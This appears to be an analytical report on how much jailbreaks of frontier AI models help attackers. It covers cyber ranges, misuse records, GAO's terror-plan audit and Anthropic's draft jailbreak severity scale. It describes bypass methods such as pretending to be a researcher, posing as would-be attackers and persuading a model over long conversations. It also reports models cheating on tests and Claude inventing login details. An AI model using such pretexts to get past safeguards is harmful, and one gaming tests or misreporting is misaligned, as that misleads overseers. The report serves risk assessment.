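| OpenAI, 2024 | Reduced, in a research version of GPT-4. | Fairly close to a jailbreak, but of a very old model. |
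| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Removed. | Closest to a universal jailbreak that works every time. |
| Active Site, 2025 | Safety classifiers off. | Useful, though the harmless tasks gave the models little reason to refuse. |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | On, but 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty. | Shows what people could get without much of a jailbreak. |
| Amazon, 2026 | A pre-release model, before Amazon added safeguards in response to the results. | Shows what those added safeguards were meant to withhold. |

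None of these trials measured what people did with a working jailbreak. A model with its safeguards removed is an imperfect substitute. A real jailbreak would usually help less, because it may fail halfway through a long project or unblock only some of the questions. But removing safeguards can also make a model worse. Anthropic says that its unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous tasks, and may have been more overconfident than the normal version.

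If nearly nine in ten novices could get dual-use information from the models of 2025 with little difficulty, as the Scale AI and SecureBio figure suggests, a jailbreak of those models would have added little for the questions in the study. Participants were answering test questions, though, and the models might have refused openly malicious requests more often. Fable 5 launched a year later with almost all biology requests blocked, so a jailbreak of that model would unblock far more. The main evidence on how much this would help an attacker comes from Anthropic's trials without safeguards, which involved about a dozen people per group and ended with written plans.

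## Measuring the help given to cyberattackers

Researchers can test cyberattacks much more directly than biological ones. They can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model can break in. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this test 12 times on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and it broke in every time. But AISI tested the model alone, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. An assessor still has to work out how much of that ability a jailbreak would give a real attacker, and whether it would help with the hard parts of an attack.

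### Splitting an attack into stages

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a chain of stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying its data. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use this chain to identify where a model would most reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. They worry most about stages that only well-resourced groups could manage. If a model makes those stages much easier, many more people can attempt the whole attack.

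The team first chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, drawing partly on a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts by real attackers to use AI. Because the catalogue counts attempts, it is good evidence of what attackers want from AI but weak evidence of how much AI helps them. The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources, and picked tests of the skills those stages require. The last step is to estimate from a model's results how much it would reduce the resources needed for each stage.

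To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, assuming that a Google security expert of middling skill did the work. The team counted a stage of an attack as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least a tenth of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
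|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target and its systems | 19.2% | 7 |
| Tool-building | Writes or adapts malicious software | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Final actions | Steals, alters or destroys data | 17.6% | 5 |

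On these averages, a model that halved the cost of tool-building would cut the total cost of an attack by about 18 per cent, while one that halved the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2 per cent.

The estimates are rough, and a single espionage campaign raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates are also for a skilled attacker. A novice may be unable to complete some stage however much they spend, even if it takes up only 3 per cent of an expert's budget. A jailbreak that helps with a cheap stage could therefore matter a lot to a novice but very little to an expert.

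Rodriguez and Popa's team used 50 private challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. Because the challenges are private, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In early 2025 an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time on challenges that tested avoiding detection and similar skills, but only 6.25 per cent of the time on those that tested exploiting flaws. The team concluded that models of that time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

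The scores are out of date, but the method is still useful because it focuses on the stages that hold attackers back. Its main weakness is that the challenges test a model working alone, so the savings for a human attacker were inferred from the scores rather than measured.

### What the strongest models could do by late 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for models to attack. Its earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

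Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 times, has stronger defences and no planted route. It took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without any hints about how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

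The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges, and it is much stronger evidence of independent skill than following a planted path.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats. The range had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and the testers had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they could skip part of the attack. A real security team would have had many hours to notice the intruder. But a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the models' results.

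AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That seems fair, but the support is partial. Part of OpenAI's definition of that threshold concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, while Zero Energy is one small simulated network.

Open-weight models lag behind the strongest models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the US testing centre, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well below that level, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, so by December a jailbreak that only gave an attacker Mythos 5's ability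 at such tasks would add little, though a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could add much more.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker who finds a software flaw must still write an exploit for it, while a defender can often fix the flaw without one. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them therefore helps defenders more than attackers. A single score for "cyber capability" does not distinguish between these two skills.

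ExploitBench tests only the second skill, because the model is given a known flaw and has to produce a working exploit. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent. The company suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on this version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Prior exposure to the answers may explain much of the gap, though the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

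During that test, Astra also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results cover both skills and are the most direct evidence for the Critical rating. But OpenAI ran the assessments itself, and a few successes with experts in charge don't show how often the model would succeed for someone else.

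*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's tests of how well the model finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

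Anthropic's result for Mythos 5 on the Firefox flaws can't be compared with any of these percentages, because each test uses different flaws and gives the model different tools and amounts of time.

### Why the scores can mislead

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. Under AISI's standard settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

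The settings keep results comparable over time, but they understate what models can do. Each task is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and a well-funded attacker could use far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit.

Cheating can inflate scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which all five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of the intended route. A tester who counts only the final answer may credit a model with a skill it didn't use. But a real attacker wouldn't care about the rules, so some of this behaviour is evidence of ability.

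Tests also quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Once every strong model scores near 100 per cent, evaluators can't use the test to distinguish a dangerous new model from last year's.

### Helping novices and speeding up experts

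The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise or carry out whole attacks on its own. The frameworks generally leave out how much a model helps skilled state groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

Few cyber studies compare how people perform with and without a model, as the biology trials did. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) made this comparison with volunteers attempting hacking tasks, and found that a Llama 3 model made no statistically significant difference. That model was far weaker than today's models. AISI didn't measure how much the Zero Energy models would help a human attacker.

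Zero Energy still provides indirect evidence about novices. If a model can complete an attack alone, a novice needs only to get access to it, set it up and point it at a target. The model could then raise the novice's chance of success from nearly zero to nearly one.

This assumes that the jailbreak keeps working throughout the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires a model to take 100 steps that a safeguard would normally block. If the jailbreak gets past the safeguard 99 per cent of the time at each step, independently, the whole attack gets through about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 95 per cent per step, the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent. An attacker could retry a blocked step, but repeated blocks give the developer more chances to notice. This is why it mattered that the British testers' jailbreak of Fable 5 could not reliably get the model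 through a long task.

OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did not refuse the remaining 8.5 per cent, though the classifiers and account monitoring might still have caught them. That failure rate matters more if an attacker needs one useful answer than if the attack needs hundreds.

A narrow jailbreak is mainly useful to skilled attackers. Someone who can already do six of the seven stages may need help with only one, and can spot and correct the model's mistakes. A novice who wants the model to do everything needs something close to a universal jailbreak. Experts also gain from being able to make many attempts. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts like the median one on Zero Energy.

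### What attackers have done with Claude

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published record of real misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most attackers used Claude for preparation. Of the 832 attackers, 560 (about two thirds) used it to write malware, and only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. People apparently still did most of the live work inside victims' systems. Zero Energy shows that newer models can do this work alone.

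The attackers' skill made surprisingly little difference to how they used the model. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI can now perform advanced steps for less sophisticated attackers. That is plausible, but the counts don't show whether the techniques worked.

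Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The score adds the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an attacker who wrote working malware but never used it still gets a substantial score. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate but doesn't work for estimating harm. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

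The mapping is also a poor guide to jailbreaks because it records what attackers did with Claude, not which safeguards they had to bypass. Some requests may have looked like ordinary programming. Anthropic has since added cyber classifiers to its most capable models, so similar attackers would now face stronger safeguards.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The group got round the model's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Claude then studied targets, exploited flaws, stole credentials and collected data, needing human input only at a few key moments. People chose the targets, built the software that linked the steps together and approved the most important decisions.

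Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group broke into only a small number of its targets. The share of work is also a poor measure of uplift, because designing the system and choosing the targets may have required most of the skill while taking only a tenth of the time.

Outside researchers disputed how much the case proved. Some complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account or look for the same attackers. Others doubted that the model had acted as independently as Anthropic suggested, and noted that the group relied on common open-source tools. Anthropic partly supported these doubts by reporting that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which people then had to check.

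The later mapping gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, which let the model carry out one stage after another. If they are right, the group needed the jailbreak, but someone with the same jailbreak and only an ordinary chat window would have had a much weaker tool.

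### What Google and OpenAI have reported

Google has recorded government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using its Gemini models. Rodriguez and Popa's team report that attackers used AI to research published flaws, study target organisations, improve scripts and write more convincing scam emails. Google reported in January 2025 that attackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini without success, and that the model mainly made them more productive at familiar tasks. People still had to choose the targets and run the attacks.

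By November 2025, Google had seen a China-linked group misrepresent its purpose and get help that Gemini had at first refused. Google also described malware that used a language model while it ran. Outside researchers considered the malware crude and easy to detect.

OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 described attackers who used ChatGPT to write and debug pieces of code. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the attackers had to combine the pieces into malware themselves. OpenAI concluded that its models had sped up existing methods without giving attackers new ones. As with Anthropic's case, outsiders couldn't check this conclusion against the original conversations.

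These reports are about a year older than the models that solved Zero Energy. They are decent evidence that attackers got modest help from 2025 models, but very weak evidence about what attackers could do with a jailbroken Astra.

### What the records miss

A provider sees only its own users. If an attacker plans an operation with one company's model and writes the malware with another's, each company sees only part of the attack and may underestimate it. Anthropic's 832 accounts are an even narrower group, because investigators included only those with enough detail to map. Careful attackers who revealed little about their plans are probably missing.

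Changes in detection can also look like changes in behaviour. Suppose half of all malicious users are high-risk throughout the year, and a company always catches half of the low-risk ones. If it catches 25 per cent of the high-risk users in the first six months and 64 per cent in the second, their share of its banned accounts rises from 33 to 56 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's main finding without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a rise in requests for help inside networks. This is some evidence of a real change, though better detection could affect that too.

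The records include failed attacks as well as successful ones, which makes them useful for spotting new methods early but inflates any estimate of harm based on the number of accounts. A company may also never learn what happened after its model produced malware, so some successes go uncounted.

The largest gap is the use of downloaded models, which leaves no record with any provider. Evidence from victims can partly fill it. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers work faster and search more thoroughly than people do without AI, but they exploit old weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get.

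In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The later rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't mean that the total number of attacks has grown, because existing attackers may have switched to AI tools. It also doesn't show that jailbreaks caused the rise. Attackers don't need a jailbreak if they use an open model with its safeguards removed, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

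## Testing whether chatbots help plan terrorist attacks

Instructions for bombings and shootings have long been public and one attack does limited harm, so developers worry less about them than about pathogens or hacking. But bombings and shootings are the attacks in which people have died and investigators have found that the attacker used a chatbot. In 2026 a US watchdog, a counter-terrorism organisation and the Department of Homeland Security each showed chatbots helping to plan such attacks. The counter-terrorism organisation also tried to measure whether chatbots helped more than a search engine would.

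### The covert audit

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, posed as would-be attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and won't disclose which platform produced which plan.

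All four platforms produced a plan with a method and a specific target in under 12 hours, and three also suggested when to attack. Every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but GAO got past these safeguards with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". These were therefore jailbreaks, but they probably didn't take much skill.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, by one company's account, about a third of more than 300 GAO prompts got benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, replied that the testers still got the information they were after. He is right that the safeguards failed, but the roughly 100 refusals also warned the company about one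 user, and a real attacker would still have had to buy materials and carry out the plan. GAO ended its test once it had a plan, so the audit can't show whether a developer would have alerted the police in time.

*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO calls a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Investigators did their own research, visited sites and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. These checks are much better evidence than a screenshot, but GAO didn't test every step, and expert confirmation that a design would work doesn't show that a novice could build it.

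The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one had roads in the wrong places and another didn't account for walls that would have blocked the attacker's view. An attacker who visited the site beforehand, as GAO did, would probably notice both.

GAO tested each platform only once, and Walsh said the results were not a statistically significant sample. If such attempts worked half the time, four successes in a row would still happen one time in 16. The audit is good evidence that an attempt can succeed, but it gives little information about how often one would.

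### What a search engine would have given

According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The page gives no measurement to support "weeks or months", and GAO's summary of its method doesn't mention anyone planning the same attacks with only a search engine.

The audit showed that the safeguards failed and that the plans were broadly sound. It had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the chatbots added to what people could have planned without them. The information was already public, so any added help came from finding it faster and putting it together.

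The time a chatbot saves could matter a lot. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. If that is right, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot takes 340 hours of work besides the planning, and that a chatbot cuts the planning from 160 hours to 12. The total falls from 500 hours to 352, and about 42 per cent more people see the plot through (500 ÷ 352 ≈ 1.42). If planning with a search engine takes only 20 hours, the chatbot cuts the total from 360 hours to 352, and the increase is about 2 per cent.

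The dropout rule is only a rough generalisation, but the example shows how much depends on how long planning takes without a chatbot. GAO could measure that time fairly cheaply by giving other investigators the same scenarios and a search engine with AI features switched off. Experts could then grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which, as experts did in Amazon's trial.

The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, Google said the same of its models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. This is a good reason not to assume the results apply to current models, but only another test could show whether the new safeguards work. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said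 it couldn't verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. That objection is sound, because one attempt per platform, split between two scenarios, can't show which company's safeguards are better.

### Harmful help without a jailbreak

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies to stop terrorists using their services, ran a pilot test without jailbreaks. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each exchange was a single question and answer, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, no stated purpose, and a benign purpose such as research.

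The pilot measured uplift by comparing the model's answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a comparable time. An automated agent ran the equivalent searches, and graders judged how far the model's answer went beyond the results. They also had to consider accuracy for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

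Almost one-third of the answers gave meaningful uplift by this standard. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining answers helped more than a search would have. In 15 per cent of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content.

The one-third figure is a share of answers and doesn't mean that a chatbot makes an attack a third more likely to succeed. One useful answer falls far short of a complete plan. The figure also depends on which questions the testers chose, because models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests in some other areas, such as keeping a plot secret.

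Two of the 27 models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model gave the same number of answers, and all of those two models' compliant answers counted as uplift, the uplift figure for the other 25 would be about 28 per cent. That is lower than the figure for all 27, but it doesn't change the finding much.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as lower bounds, since a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. That is a good argument about persistent users, but the search baseline could make the figures too high. If the agent missed publicly available information, the graders would have counted it as uplift.

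In the pilot, models complied with 17 per cent of requests that openly stated a harmful purpose. When testers kept the technical content the same but gave research as the purpose, compliance rose to 42 per cent. A terrorist who pretends to be a researcher is getting round a safeguard, so the pretence is a jailbreak, though a very simple one. The 17 per cent is therefore better evidence that models give harmful help without a jailbreak. It would be about 11 per cent without the two stripped models, assuming those two complied with these requests as often as with the rest.

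Klempner, who works at the AI safety company Alice, describes a similar test by the company from February 2026. Its researchers used only conversation and persuasion. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from acquiring a dangerous biological material to using it, and experts with doctorates checked the outputs. Klempner says the model gave this help without a technical jailbreak, but also compares the method to a known kind of jailbreaking that gradually weakens a model's refusals over a long conversation. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the pilot's single questions that models help without a jailbreak, though it is closer to how a patient attacker would behave.

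An assessor judging a reported jailbreak should first ask the model the same questions without the jailbreak. If the model already answers most questions about keeping a plot secret, the jailbreak adds little help with secrecy, and blocking it won't stop the model from answering. A jailbreak that gets reliable answers about explosives could add much more, because models usually refuse those questions.

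### The demonstration for Congress

On 22 April 2026, the Department of Homeland Security showed jailbroken models to members of the House of Representatives in a closed briefing. Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), a newsletter account, quotes several of the members. Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andrew Garbarino, who asked about a kidnapping, said the answer came in under three seconds. Andy Ogles was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain.

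A demonstration like this can prove that jailbroken models exist and will answer questions that an ordinary chatbot refuses, which is useful information for legislators who have only seen the refusals.

The demonstration can't prove that the models' answers were right. A model can produce a fluent answer about a nuclear bomb in three seconds even if the design wouldn't work, and most politicians couldn't tell. Someone with a correct design would still need enriched uranium. The demonstration also doesn't show how hard the safeguards were to remove, since the organisers could prepare the models in advance. Legislators would have learned more if the department had put the same questions to a search engine and asked a specialist to mark both sets of answers.

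### Attackers who used chatbots

Real cases avoid some of these problems because the attacker intended harm. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said a soldier who set off an explosion there had used ChatGPT while planning it. The soldier was the only person who died. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and warned against illegal activity.

According to a federal complaint from June 2025, a man who carried out a bombing in California that killed only himself had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The complaint also accuses another man of shipping materials to the bomber and spending about two weeks with him, during which they carried out experiments. If that is true, a person gave the bomber far more practical help than a chatbot could.

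In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting the year before. According to Control Plane, prosecutors had reviewed logs in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the suspect on guns, ammunition and tactics. ABC News reports that authorities have also found that a gunman in Canada used AI to plan a mass shooting. It adds that Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

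These findings show that attackers use chatbots, but not that any attack would have failed, or killed fewer people, without one. To show that, investigators would need to know what the attacker already knew, whether they followed the chatbot's advice, and whether they would have found the same advice elsewhere. Chat logs can help answer the first two questions but provide little evidence on the third. Klempner writes that nearly half of lone attackers already consult bomb-making manuals or similar material, so many of them could realistically use a manual instead of a chatbot.

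The findings also don't show that the attackers needed a jailbreak. If ChatGPT gave the advice in the Florida case in response to ordinary questions, better jailbreak defences would not have prevented it.

A chatbot could also influence an attack without providing technical information. Klempner cites a study of lone attackers between 1990 and 2012 in which 52.9 per cent were socially isolated, and argues that a chatbot can act as their partner and mentor. Its encouragement might sustain someone who would otherwise have given up. This is plausible, and a test that compares a model's answers with search results would miss it. But it is very hard to prove from a chat log that encouragement had this effect, because the person may have been determined to attack before the conversation began.

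Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI acted as an operational assistant. They are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. The count will probably rise even if chatbots make no difference, because people, including attackers, increasingly use them for tasks they once did with a search engine.

### Predictions about a first major attack

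Writing down in advance how an attack might happen can make later judgements less dependent on hindsight. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. They outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

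A falsifiable prediction is one that evidence could prove wrong. An invented example is "the attacker will use a model less than a year old", whereas "AI will make terrorism worse" is too vague to check. The Belfer predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so the bombings and shootings described above can't confirm or refute them. After an attack that they do cover, investigators would need to establish which model the attacker used, whether its safeguards were working, and what it contributed that the attacker couldn't have got elsewhere.

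## Scoring the severity of a reported jailbreak

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, usually before anyone has used it in an attack. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government judged Fable 5 very differently, and they had no common scale that might have shown where they disagreed. In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop CJS.

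### How the scale works

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
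- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets 0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a level in between, for techniques that testers could find with standard effort.

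Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could require very skilled prompting and still produce nothing useful to an experienced hacker.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports, for example, that Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials.

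A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising the level if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Other reasons to raise it are that the weakness will take a long time to fix, or that it becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed weakness.

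### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) reports that the flaw became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity rating.

Anthropic's appendix describes three scenarios in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found it, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is more severe. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model finds the same flaw.

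The flaw is still dangerous at Level 0, but attackers don't need the jailbreak to exploit it. *Unraveling Log4Shell* points out that the flaw remains a threat until every vulnerable copy of Log4j is protected.

A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned in an earlier report on cyber thresholds that capabilities that are advanced today may become commonplace. A jailbreak that deserves a high score in July could deserve a much lower one in December if a free model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro offers the same skills by then. The rule against lowering a level can't sensibly apply to a fresh assessment like this, since Anthropic's own example drops to zero.

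The example also shows why scorers need some discretion in applying the scale. In 2021, a technique that could find only Log4Shell would have scored 0 for breadth, even though the flaw was among the most serious ever found.

### Scoring the Fable 5 report

The public facts are enough to roughly score the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported. The scores below are illustrative, using a scale of 0 to 4 for every axis.

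| Axis | Public facts | Score | How much is guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested produced the same exploit demonstration. | 0 | Little, for what the researchers obtained. A lot, for what else the technique could have unblocked. |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws and led to one exploit. | 1–2 | Some. There are no public results for other kinds of task. |
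| Ease of weaponisation | A reworded request was enough, but the researchers then did several steps by hand. | 2–3 | Some. The success rate isn't public. |
| Discoverability | Amazon had the technique within two days of the launch and reported it privately. | 0–4 | Almost all of it. |

If Anthropic ran its comparison properly, the scoring stops at capability gain and the report is rated CJS-0. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, was Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model and had been available since October 2025.

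If the technique could have given attackers Mythos 5's full ability to write exploits, as officials seem to have feared, the capability gain might be 3 or 4, and the total would be between 6 and 13 out of 16. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on every public fact and still score the jailbreak very differently.

Discoverability is hard to score because the draft gives conflicting instructions. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score, but one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets 0. Amazon's technique could qualify for both scores, particularly if the five other companies that contacted officials had found it independently. It would make more sense for confidentiality to lower the score only slightly when other people could find the technique within days, since they could do so even if the first finder told no one.

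The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably score higher than Amazon's. It worked on a range of offensive questions and sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. The capability gain was probably above zero, given how far Mythos 5 exceeded older models at writing exploits, but this is a guess because the institute hasn't published the outputs. The jailbreak's discoverability score would be low because a skilled government team found the technique and kept it confidential.

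### CNAS's axes and long tasks

On 26 June, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use when it receives a jailbreak report. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, given what attackers already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, for cyber tasks only | Universality, within one field or across several |
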